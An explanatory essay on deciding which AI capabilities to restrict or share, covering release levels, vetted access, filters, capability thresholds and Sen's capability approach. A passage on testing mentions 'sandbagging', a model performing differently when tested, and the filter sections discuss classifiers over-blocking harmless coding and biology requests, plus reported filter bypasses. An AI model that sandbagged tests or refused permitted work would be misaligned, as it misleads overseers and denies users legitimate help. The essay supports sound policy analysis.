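# Deciding which AI capabilities to restrict and which to share widely

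## What is being decided, and what the options are

An AI capability is a kind of task that an AI system can do, such as translating a contract or finding a security flaw in a program. A decision about access determines who may use a capability, in what form and for how long. For most capabilities this is an ordinary commercial decision. It becomes difficult when the same capability is useful both to people who protect something and to people who want to damage it, because opening it to one group may also open it to the other. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, noted that the organisations developing AI systems largely made these decisions themselves, and that no standards body defined responsible release.

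Finding flaws in software is a task of this kind. A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make a computer do something its owner never allowed, and an exploit is a working method for doing so. People who repair software and people who break into it search for flaws in much the same way, and differ only in what they do with the ones they find. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a model trained for this search in *GPT‑6 Cyber* (5 November 2026). According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, all rated high in severity by its maker, Mozilla, and to build working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. Mozilla has since repaired many of the Firefox flaws. Volz and Freedman reported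 in *AI helps find major security bug in Java* that a start-up called Calif used the same model to find a critical flaw in Java, a programming language that banks, hospitals and airlines rely on. Oracle released a repair on 17 November.

Attackers use AI for the same work. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) describes a shift towards attacks that run without human direction, and Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains how one such system worked. Software updates are public, and the lines that changed tend to reveal the flaw that was just fixed. The system compared versions of popular website software around the clock, worked out what each update had fixed, wrote an attack and launched it at sites still running the old version. Finding a flaw does not always require an expert. Otto, a reporter with no coding experience, used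 two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin on more than 40,000 sites in six hours (*I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, 2026). OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to customers it has approved, so some of this capability is open to anyone while the strongest versions are restricted.

In philosophy and development economics, "capability" has a different meaning. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum use it for a being's real opportunity to do or be something valuable, such as to live in good health. More AI capability need not bring more capability in Sen's sense. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (2026) describes a test in which researchers at the security company Forescout used generally available models to search ten pieces of networking software. They confirmed 99 flaws, 66 of them new, and spent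 roughly $1,200 to $2,300 on the models. The software runs in products including medical devices and industrial equipment, some of which no longer have a vendor who could repair them. If a clinic owns such a device, the AI's success in finding flaws does not help the clinic treat patients more safely, and the clinic is worse off if an attacker runs the same search. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI* likewise reports that experts still consider repair the real bottleneck.

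### Weights, hosting and safeguards

An AI model today consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model does its tasks well. Anyone who has the files containing the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A developer can keep the files and let other people send requests to its computers, which is called hosted access. Or it can publish the files for download, in which case the model has open weights.

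Safeguards are measures against harmful use. Some are trained into the model's weights, such as refusals of certain requests. Others run outside the model. For GPT-6 Cyber, Help Net Security lists monitoring for actions outside the user's authorisation, protection against stolen credentials and checks that block high-risk assistance. Someone who downloads a model gets none of the outside safeguards and can train the refusals away. The developer also cannot recall the copies, which is why releasing weights openly needs a separate and more careful decision.

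### The range of release options

Developers can keep a system entirely private, publish all of it, or choose something in between. Solaiman arranged these options as a gradient of six levels, using generative systems (those that produce text, images and similar material) that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with selected results | DeepMind's Gopher |
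| Gradual or staged | Successive versions, at intervals | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | An interface for sending requests and reading answers | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | A connection for other programs, sometimes with the option of further training | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, without some other components such as the training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | All components, including weights, data and code | BLOOM |

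More open release lets outside researchers examine a system more thoroughly and spreads power over it more widely, but it leaves the developer fewer ways to prevent misuse. The term "hosted access" covers access through either an interface or an API (application programming interface), because the provider keeps the weights in both cases.

What to release, to whom and when are separate decisions, so the six levels do not quite form a single scale. Staged release concerns timing, and a developer could apply it to an API as easily as to a download. Solaiman treats gating, the selection of who gets access, as an additional choice that can accompany an interface, an API or a download. For example, OpenAI provides GPT-6 Cyber through an API and its coding tool Codex, but only after approval. This is vetted access, meaning hosted access for users whose identity, purpose or institution the provider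 has checked. Vetting also has degrees. Todd reports that in October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, merged two security programmes into three tiers of access.

A system does not always stay at the level of access its developer chooses. Stability AI first offered hosted access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and the weights leaked 12 days later. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) recounts that Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA to academics and others case by case, and that the weights were circulating publicly a week later. It also describes how Google withheld the code for a technique that clones visual styles, and one person reproduced the technique in 11 days. Solaiman therefore calls gated downloads an unreliable but still somewhat useful barrier.

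OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It released a version with 124 million parameters (weights) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion nine months after the first (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). The company feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation in email and automated abuse on social media. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the delay as an attempt to allow time for testing, preparation and society to adjust, and proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access in such a release. During the staged release, four research institutions studied GPT-2's misuse, detectability and biases under agreements with OpenAI, and a group of students built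 and published a similar model. OpenAI found minimal evidence of misuse but conceded that it could not observe states and other skilled actors well. We can't determine from this finding whether the delay worked or the danger was small to begin with. The team concluded that secrecy was no longer workable once OpenAI had described the model and released smaller versions, because motivated people could replicate the rest.

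In Solaiman's record, closed and limited releases of language models became more common after GPT-2, especially for powerful models from large companies. The record ends in 2022. By early 2025, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek had published the weights of very large models.

### Use without possession

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposes that developers let people use a model in some ways without giving them the model file, which could be copied. Laboratories that make DNA to order already control access in this way, screening each order before they send the customer the sequence.

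The arrangement needs use controls, which govern who may use the system and for what purpose. These can be built into the software or applied through procedures. For example, a developer who does not want a language model to make medical diagnoses could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who intend to diagnose. The arrangement also needs controls on modification and reproduction, so that users cannot retrain the model, or build their own version, without the restrictions. Shevlane accepts that a developer could build both kinds of control into software that runs on the user's own machine, but considers hosted access far more suitable because the provider can monitor how people use the system and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous.

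Shevlane considers publishing only part of a system a poor option, because no amount of practical knowledge is enough for the beneficial applications but too little for the harmful ones. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often gave offensive answers. They published the model but withheld the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could get no text unless they found a replacement for the missing code online, which gave them the full chatbot.

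Structured access is somewhat difficult to apply to finding software flaws, because an authorised tester and an attacker may ask for an exploit in identical words, and a filter that reads only the request cannot distinguish them. The provider has to check who is asking and whether they have permission to test the target, so a great deal depends on the vetting and who does it. Shevlane argues that structured access need not centralise power in technology companies, because they could hand decisions about access to other bodies, or governments could regulate them. That is possible in principle, but OpenAI itself approves the customers for GPT-6 Cyber.

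### Available and usable

A published model may still be useless to most people. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's availability from its accessibility, which depends on computing power, money, technical usability, and whether the model suits the user's purpose and language. It reports that in early 2025, a user needed at least eight specialised processors, at about $25,000 each, to run Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The longest inputs at full precision required twelve, so the total was $200,000 to $300,000 before the cost of servers. The processors for DeepSeek v3 cost about $256,000, but DeepSeek's hosted service charged at most $0.27 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $1.10 per million tokens of output.

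Hosted access to a closed model may be more useful to a small clinic or a student than a free download. But the cost of hardware shouldn't be counted as a safeguard, because it hinders well-funded attackers least, anyone can rent processors by the hour, and DeepSeek's smaller derived models could already run on a personal computer. Solaiman and colleagues also point out that easy interfaces help people without technical training, including those with harmful aims.

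### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Advocates of wide access often speak of democratising AI. Seger and colleagues found four different aims behind the phrase:

- **Use:** making AI systems easier for many people to use.
- **Development:** enabling more people to build and adapt systems, as when over 1,000 volunteers developed BLOOM, a language model for 46 languages.
- **Profits:** spreading the wealth that AI brings to its owners. Under the proposed Windfall Clause, for example, firms would bind themselves to donate part of any profits above a set share of world output, such as 1%.
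- **Governance:** giving more people influence over how anyone uses, develops and shares AI.

These aims can conflict. If the public wants a dangerous capability restricted, democratic governance requires limits on its use and development. A capability can also benefit many people without being widely used. For example, few people besides pharmaceutical researchers have much need for an AI system that discovers drugs, and the same system can help someone design toxins. Those researchers could use it under controlled conditions while the resulting medicines go to everyone.

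Seger and colleagues conclude that governance comes before the other three aims, since wide use, development and profit-sharing are valuable only so far as they fit the interests and values of the people affected. This is a persuasive argument against assuming that openness is democratic in itself, but it is less help in showing which decision is right. They claim only that a fair process gives a decision legitimacy, and they acknowledge that existing democratic institutions have authority only within their own borders, whereas a published model can be used anywhere. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues have since set out milestones for democratic governance in *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024). Researchers often use "democratisation" more loosely. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) found that, among the language processing and machine learning papers it examined for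 this theme, 75% did not state what democratisation was for and 59% did not state what would bring it about. Seger and colleagues suggest the term "broad accessibility", which is clearer when a speaker means only that everyone should have the system.

### The questions a decision must answer

The questions below build on one another, but answering a later one can mean revisiting an earlier one. For instance, the harm from a capability depends on the form in which people receive it.

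1. Which AI capability is at issue, and can the developer restrict it without restricting the rest of the model?
2. What is access worth, and to which beneficiaries, including any that are not persons?
3. How much harm would access add to what people can already do with existing tools (the marginal risk)?
4. Do attackers or defenders gain more, and how long a head start can defenders get?
5. Would restriction or sharing give a few people or organisations the means to override everyone else's choices?
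6. Who should receive access, in what form and for how long, and should the developer publish the weights?
7. How should the decision-maker weigh these considerations when they point in different directions?
8. Who has the right to decide, and how can others challenge or revise the decision?

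## Defining the AI capability and separating it from the rest of the model

A model that can find a flaw in a program can usually also write the repair, explain the flaw to a student and draft an email about it. These abilities come from the same weights, so a decision about the whole model affects many uses that raise no concern. The decision-maker therefore has to define the capability that causes concern and find out whether the developer can withhold it while sharing the rest.

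### What a usable definition contains

"Cyber" is too broad a definition. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out when the company's models need stronger safeguards, includes tools and operations for both defence and attack in its cybersecurity category. This is adequate for naming a field to monitor, but as a rule about access it would put a technician who installs updates at a hospital in the same class as a criminal who writes ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a narrower category, "cyber offense", for the risk of enabling large and sophisticated attacks. But this category describes a harm, and testers need a specific task to give a model.

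A usable definition specifies the task, the level of skill and how much the model does without human direction. For example, a capability could be defined as finding flaws in compiled programs that other widely available models miss, and building working exploits for those flaws without expert guidance. (A compiled program is the version a computer runs, not the source code programmers write.) Testers can check whether a model has this capability, and engineers can try to build a filter for it.

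A precise definition is useful because closely related abilities can improve at different rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test on 228 open-source projects. Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in 78.7% of trials, and another Claude model, Opus 5, did so in 79.4%. But Mythos 5.1 took control of the program on 17 targets, and Opus 5 on only 4. A single rating for "cyber" would hide the fact that the two models are about equally good at finding flaws but differ in their ability to exploit them.

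For the filters on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replaced "cyber" with four classes of use. "Dual use" means useful for both protection and harm.

| Class | Examples | What the filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, removal of stolen data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
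| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Repairing known flaws, debugging, analysing logs, security training | Allow |

Anthropic prohibits the first class because those activities help attackers far more than they help defenders. The border between the two middle classes changes over time because it depends partly on what other models can do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. If someone had tricked a model into finding it then, when no other tool could, the breach would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so a model that found it would give an attacker nothing new. A definition that depends on what other models can do therefore needs a date and a plan for revising it.

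Anthropic has already revised its own restrictions. Fable 5.1 lets all users look for flaws in source code but still blocks them from doing so in compiled programs, because Anthropic reasons that people without the source code are more often attackers. This distinction seems sensible, though it also blocks defenders who have only the compiled version, perhaps including owners of the discontinued devices that Forescout examined.

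### The levels that developers have set

Developers also use thresholds, levels of ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical capability creates a new kind of route to such harm. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns known chemical and biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold concerns novel ones.

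| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to equipment, make a regulated or new biological threat with no human involvement |
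| OpenAI High, cybersecurity | Remove existing limits on the scale of attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| OpenAI Critical, cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems with no human involvement, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
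| Anthropic CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a first degree in science, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them, with potentially catastrophic results |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Replace the scarce experts whose shortage is now the main obstacle to developing new weapons with that potential |

These thresholds specify most of what "cyber" leaves out: a task, the person the model helps and, at the Critical level, the amount of human involvement. OpenAI's biological threshold also sets a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021. This keeps the standard from slipping as each new model becomes the comparison for the next, but it doesn't measure what one further release would add.

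ChatGPT Agent reached High for biological risk in July 2025, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for its next model, Astra. On 1 September, it designated Astra its first model at that level in *Path to Astra*. The August announcement repeated the 2025 threshold for Critical cybersecurity capability, but the wording may soon change. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI is revising the whole framework.

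Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It judged the model weak at producing new ideas, poor at strategy and prone to mistakes that only an expert would notice. Anthropic (2026) revised the CB-2 threshold in May to match the danger more closely.

Anthropic and OpenAI both strengthen safeguards when they can't show that a model is below a threshold, so these placements are not quite measurements. Anthropic acknowledges that it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1, and describes its treatment of earlier models as conservative. In its first statement about Astra, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out the higher level. This caution is right for severe harms, but it makes a model's level weaker evidence of its actual ability than it appears.

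### Why a test can understate ability

A model may score low because it cannot do a task, or because the testers did not get it to do the task. The simplest cause in the second case is that the model refuses. Anthropic found that safety training lowered scores on several biological tests, so it used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without that training, though this version also refused occasionally.

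Test results also depend on time, tools and persistence. In one of Anthropic's tests of exploit development, Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 of 16 possible steps in a single attempt. The average rose to 12.61 when the testing software prompted the model to continue after it stopped early. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its earlier tests had omitted basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use it. It also lists "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in a test than in real use, as a research concern.

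Tests of the model alone can miss what a competent person can achieve with it. Anthropic had five teams spend 16 hours planning how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists, three had only general microbiologists, and all had help from people skilled at using AI. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The sample was small, and participants could only guess what they would have done unaided, but the result supports testing people and models together.

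Tests can also overstate a capability. Mythos 5.1 built working exploits in 245 of 250 trials on an older version of Firefox, but the testers gave it crashes to start from and removed some of the browser's protections. Anthropic plans to retire a biological test partly because its automatic grader can pass designs that would not work. Experts also disagree. Two chemists rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it zero.

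A decision-maker who has to rely on such results should ask the testers:

- Which version of the model did you test, and how often did it refuse?
- What tools, time and number of attempts did you allow, and were scores still rising when you stopped?
- Who used the model, and what could the same people do without it?
- How did the test differ from a real target or laboratory?
- If the developer may publish the weights, did you retrain the model as an attacker could?
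- Who ran the test, and when will someone repeat it?

The last question matters because Anthropic ran most of its evaluations itself, and because results quickly go out of date. Axios reports that OpenAI's score on a hacking exercise rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI responded by planning as though every new model could reach the High level.

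### Filters on a hosted model

Once a capability is defined, the developer can try to block it at the point of use. Anthropic did this in June 2026 when it released one model as two products. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone and had filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5 had the same weights, but Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity filters for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic also planned a separate programme for biologists that would lift the biology filters and keep the cybersecurity ones. This design lets a provider grant a recipient one capability without the others.

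Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter works in two stages. A small detector monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A second AI model then examines the flagged exchanges, and the two results together determine whether to block. When an exchange is blocked, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the filters triggered so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly as well as Opus 4.8, even though the underlying model is much stronger.

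People can sometimes bypass filters. After a report of one such bypass led the government to intervene, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it suspects no provider can currently prevent this completely. Because filters only make a capability harder to reach, a decision-maker should not count a filtered capability as absent.

### What filters cost honest users

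Anthropic blocks some requests that it knows are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a filter the company added after the reported bypass stops that technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

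At launch, Anthropic reported that the filters activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes sessions in which the filters correctly stopped harmful requests, and it averages over many people who never mention biology or security. The more useful figure is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the filters block, measured separately for each field.

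Even a low false-positive rate can affect many people when misuse is rare. Suppose users send a million requests in a field and 100 are harmful. A filter that catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones would stop 99 harmful requests and 49,995 harmless ones, or about 500 harmless requests for each harmful one. That might be worth it to prevent a pandemic, but probably not to prevent a defaced website.

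Biologists lose the most, because Anthropic chose to send most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. This in effect withholds a whole field, which is the same mistake as defining a capability as "cyber". Anthropic knowingly did this to release the model sooner. But it also says that Mythos 5 made parts of drug design about ten times faster for its own experts, so outside researchers could lose a lot. All users of these models also lose some privacy, because Anthropic keeps their traffic for 30 days to investigate misuse.

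There is little outside evidence on wrongly blocked requests. The commentator thezvi called the filters overeager in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes an outside test that gave Fable 5 harmless multiple-choice questions from academic subjects, with Opus 4.8 as a comparison. The paper warns that any rate applies only to the time of the test, because Anthropic can adjust the filter without changing the model. Exam questions also differ from what a working biologist or programmer asks. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 blocks significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5 did, but still more than Opus 5. It would help more than any of these sources if the provider regularly published false-positive rates by field, since it can see how the filter treats real requests.

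### Removing knowledge from the training data

A developer can also prevent a model from ever learning something. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. They removed relevant documents from the training data and trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Then they tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with existing safeguards added after training, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

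Removing dangerous material from the training data offers protection that stays in the weights when someone downloads them, unlike a filter on a hosted model. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that a user or a search tool supplied. The developer must also decide what to remove before training begins, perhaps before anyone knows which capabilities the model will have. It is also harder to restore access for legitimate specialists. A provider can lift a hosted filter for a vetted vaccine researcher, but that doesn't help if the model never learned the material.

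It is also unclear how far the method extends beyond factual knowledge. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how genetic changes affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies, a skill that could also help someone design dangerous viruses. The models outperformed specialised protein models without being explicitly trained for the task. The training data presumably included related material, but finding and removing everything that contributes to such a skill would be much harder than removing descriptions of known weapons. Removing the ability to find software flaws is probably harder still, because a model learns to find them largely by learning how code works.

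### Specialist models and narrow products

Another option is to put the capability in a separate model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber. Honest specialists must apply for access and wait, but everyone else can use the general model without filters designed for specialist work.

Building a specialised model separates a capability only if the general model lacks it. Astra, a general model, reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and Anthropic's general models beat the specialised ones on the viral-shell task. When the general model also has the capability, a specialised model may still be useful to defenders, but the general model needs its own restrictions.

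A developer can also share the results of a capability through a narrow product. For example, Claude Security uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs for a person to review. It is available to every Claude Enterprise customer, including those who cannot use Mythos 5.1 directly. Customers cannot direct the model as they like, which matters more to a professional tester than to a company that wants its software repaired.

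### When separation fails

Separation fails when a harmful capability relies on the same skills as a useful one. If a filter cannot tell from a request which one the user wants, and vetting cannot establish who has a legitimate purpose, the developer can block the harmful use only by blocking legitimate work too. Once the filter blocks enough of that work, the model is of little use to people in the field, and it is misleading to call it shared. Separation also fails if the developer publishes weights that contain the capability.

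Filters on users' requests also don't protect against what a model does before release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) named risks from developing and testing models internally, and cited Astra and an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had already paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. When a model is that capable, its developer has to control the whole model, including its own employees' use of it.

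In these cases the decision-maker has to restrict the whole model or accept the risk of sharing all of it. The restriction can be temporary. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders and makers of critical software, because it did not yet have filters it trusted. Two months later it had built those filters and released Fable 5 to the public.

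## What access is worth: the capability approach

A developer can measure how many people have access to a model and whether they like it, but these measures don't show how much the model improves their lives. Amartya Sen objected similarly to using income or happiness to measure how well off people are. He proposed looking at what people are actually able to do and be, an idea known as the capability approach. Sen was not writing about AI, but his reasoning applies to any resource that some people can use much better than others.

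### Why resources and satisfaction are poor measures

In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) asked what people who believe in equality should want to equalise. One possible answer comes from utilitarians, who add up everyone's utility, meaning pleasure or the fulfilment of desires, and prefer whatever produces the largest total. A fixed sum of money produces the largest total when an extra dollar would add the same amount to each person's utility. Until then, moving money to someone who gets more from it would raise the total.

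Sen imagined a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any given income as a "pleasure-wizard" does. Suppose there is $300 to divide and each person's utility rises with the logarithm of their income. A utilitarian would give $100 to the disabled person and $200 to the pleasure-wizard. The disabled person would then have less money, as well as getting less utility from any given amount. Sen objected that utilitarianism makes the disadvantage worse for someone who gets less from extra money. He did not claim that disabled people always do.

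Another rule ranks outcomes by the utility of the worst-off person and breaks ties by the utility of the next worst-off. It would give the disabled person more, but it ignores how much people gain and how many of them there are. It ranks utilities of 3 and 2 above utilities of 10 and 1, just as it ranks them above 4 and 1. It would also override the interests of a billion people for the sake of one person who is worse off.

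Both rules also depend on utility, which can hide a disadvantage. The disabled person may be as happy as anyone else because they are cheerful by nature or have learned to expect little, and then even the second rule gives them no extra help. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* quotes Sen's later examples, including beggars, landless labourers and overworked servants who come to terms with their situation because they have to. Philosophers call preferences shaped in this way adaptive preferences. User ratings of an AI model have the same weakness. Someone who has never been able to see a doctor may be delighted with poor medical advice, so ratings may be least reliable among the people with the greatest need.

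The philosopher John Rawls compared people's shares of "primary goods" rather than their utility. These are the things he presumed every rational person wants, such as rights, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect. An advantage of this approach is that someone who is miserable without champagne has no claim to extra income. By the same reasoning, a user dissatisfied with anything but the most powerful model has no special claim to it. But Rawls's principle also gives the disabled person nothing extra. Rawls replied that hard cases can distract our moral judgement. Sen answered that everyone's needs differ, depending on health, climate, location, working conditions and even body size. He accused Rawls of a kind of fetishism for locating advantage in the goods rather than in the relation between goods and people.

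### From goods to functionings

Sen set out his alternative formally in a short book, *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). Economists had long declined to examine the content of people's preferences, as Understanding Society's *Sen on well-being* (2011) explains. Sen instead traced how a good becomes part of someone's life:

1. A person has a bundle of goods, *x*.
2. The goods have characteristics, *c(x)*. For example, a medical-advice model answers questions about symptoms, in certain languages, at any hour.
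3. The person uses those characteristics in some way, *f*, chosen from the set *F* of ways open to them.
4. The result is a combination of functionings, *b = f(c(x))*. Functionings are things a person actually does or is, such as being in good health.

Let *X* be the set of bundles the person could obtain. Their capability in Sen's sense is the set *Q* of all the combinations of functionings within their reach:

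*Q* = { *b* : *b* = *f(c(x))* for some *f* in *F* and some *x* in *X* }

Sen separates what a person manages to do and be, which he calls *b*, from how happy the person is with *b* and how valuable *b* is. For example, a bicycle can provide transport, but not to someone without legs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this person would still lack transport even if they found the bicycle delightful.

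For adults who can decide for themselves, Sen cares about the options open to them as well as the one they choose. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving may be equally undernourished, but the person fasting could eat.

Anything that affects how far a person can turn a resource into a functioning is a conversion factor. Sen listed five sources of variation in *Development as Freedom* (1999):

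- personal differences, such as age, illness and disability
- the local environment, such as climate and pollution
- social conditions, such as public services and relations between groups
- customs that determine what someone needs to take part in a community without shame
- the way families divide resources among their members

### Equal access and unequal opportunity

Suppose a health ministry gives the same medical-advice model to 1,000 people in each of two districts. In District A, 800 people can use it well, meaning they can describe their symptoms, understand the answer and act on it. In District B only 200 can, because the others lack support in their language, a reliable connection or a clinic within reach. The last two rows of the table add invented figures for actual use and satisfaction.

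| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| People with access | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who can use the model well | 800 | 200 |
| People who do use it well | 450 | 180 |
| Share of those users who are satisfied | 90% | 90% |

A ministry that looked only at access or satisfaction would conclude that the districts are equal. But four times as many people in District A have gained a capability, in Sen's sense of an opportunity. Usage figures reflect this difference better, but they don't distinguish people who can't use the model from people who prefer not to. Of District A's 550 non-users, 350 could use the model if they wished, compared with only 20 of District B's 820.

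The example also shows why a better model may not be the best investment. An improvement to the model would help the 800 people in District A who can already use it but only 200 in District B, so the gap between the districts would probably grow. Suppose that, of the 800 people in District B who cannot use the model, 100 lack only language support, 150 lack only a connection, 50 lack only a clinic, and 500 lack at least two of these. A translated version would raise the number of people in District B who can use the model from 200 to 300. To reach everyone, the ministry would have to address all three obstacles.

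### Acting for oneself and for others

In lectures published in 1985, Sen distinguished well-being freedom from agency freedom. Well-being freedom is a person's freedom to achieve things that make their own life go well. Agency freedom is their freedom to pursue whatever goals they have reason to value, including goals that don't benefit them.

Agency freedom and well-being can move in opposite directions. If a retired nurse uses the medical-advice model to help her neighbours, she can do more of what she considers important, so her agency freedom increases. But if the neighbours start calling at night, and she sleeps badly and worries about them, her own well-being may fall.

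The distinction matters for access because many of the people with the strongest case for using a dangerous AI capability want it mainly to benefit others. Security testers want to protect other people's computers, and vaccine researchers want to prevent other people's illnesses. A decision-maker who counted only the users' well-being would miss most of the value of their work. But the value of agency freedom depends on the goal. A model that helps a political extremist disable a power grid also increases their freedom to pursue something they may sincerely believe in.

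### Nussbaum's list and the freedom to harm

Sen declines to give a fixed list of valuable functionings. He argues that the people concerned should decide which functionings matter through public discussion and democratic procedures, because a philosopher's list would pre-empt the values they may come to hold. Martha Nussbaum thinks justice needs more definite commitments, so she lists ten central capabilities, in Sen's sense of the word, that a government should secure for every citizen.

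| Central capability | What a person should be able to do or have |
|---|---|
| Life | Live a life of normal length |
| Bodily health | Have good health, food and shelter |
| Bodily integrity | Move about freely, be safe from violence, make choices about sex and reproduction |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Learn, reason, create and express themselves |
| Emotions | Love, grieve and form attachments without overwhelming fear |
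| Practical reason | Form and examine their own idea of a good life |
| Affiliation | Live with others, and receive respect as an equal |
| Other species | Live with concern for animals, plants and nature |
| Play | Laugh and enjoy recreation |
| Control over one's environment | Take part in politics, own property and seek work on equal terms |

Nussbaum wants each citizen to reach a threshold in all ten central capabilities, and a surplus in one does not make up for a shortfall in another. This standard is demanding, but Ratti and Graves (2025) point out in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* that it is not clear where the thresholds lie.

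The list supports strong claims to health, education and political participation, but only indirect claims to any particular tool. A person who needs medical advice has a strong claim to it, and a model is one way to provide it. Nobody has a comparable claim to a model that writes exploits, though a professional tester's livelihood may depend on one. Restrictions on a model's help with political writing deserve more suspicion than restrictions on exploit writing, because they directly affect thought, expression and political control.

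Nussbaum also objected to Sen's speaking of freedom as a general good. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (2003), she argued that some freedoms are important, some are trivial and some are bad. A company's freedom to pollute and a man's freedom to harass women deserve no protection, and a society cannot secure other people's health and safety without limiting such freedoms. Ratti and Graves give the example of the capability to become a hitman, which is in tension with human flourishing.

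How this objection justifies a restriction depends on how capability, in Sen's sense, is defined. Some philosophers reserve the word for valuable opportunities, which excludes the ability to attack a hospital's computers. Others use it neutrally, for good and bad opportunities alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives two arguments for the neutral use. The value of a set of opportunities depends partly on the harmful things it allows, and researchers sometimes need to study harmful opportunities, such as husbands' ability to beat their wives with impunity.

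The neutral definition suits decisions about AI better. An exploit-writing model that helps an attacker also lets a tester protect the hospital. If harmful opportunities do not count, the attacker's loss of access does not count either, which seems right, but a decision-maker who has already classed exploit-writing as harmful may overlook the tester's loss. It is safer to list all the opportunities a model creates, for users and for everyone they affect, and then apply Nussbaum's judgement about which ones deserve protection.

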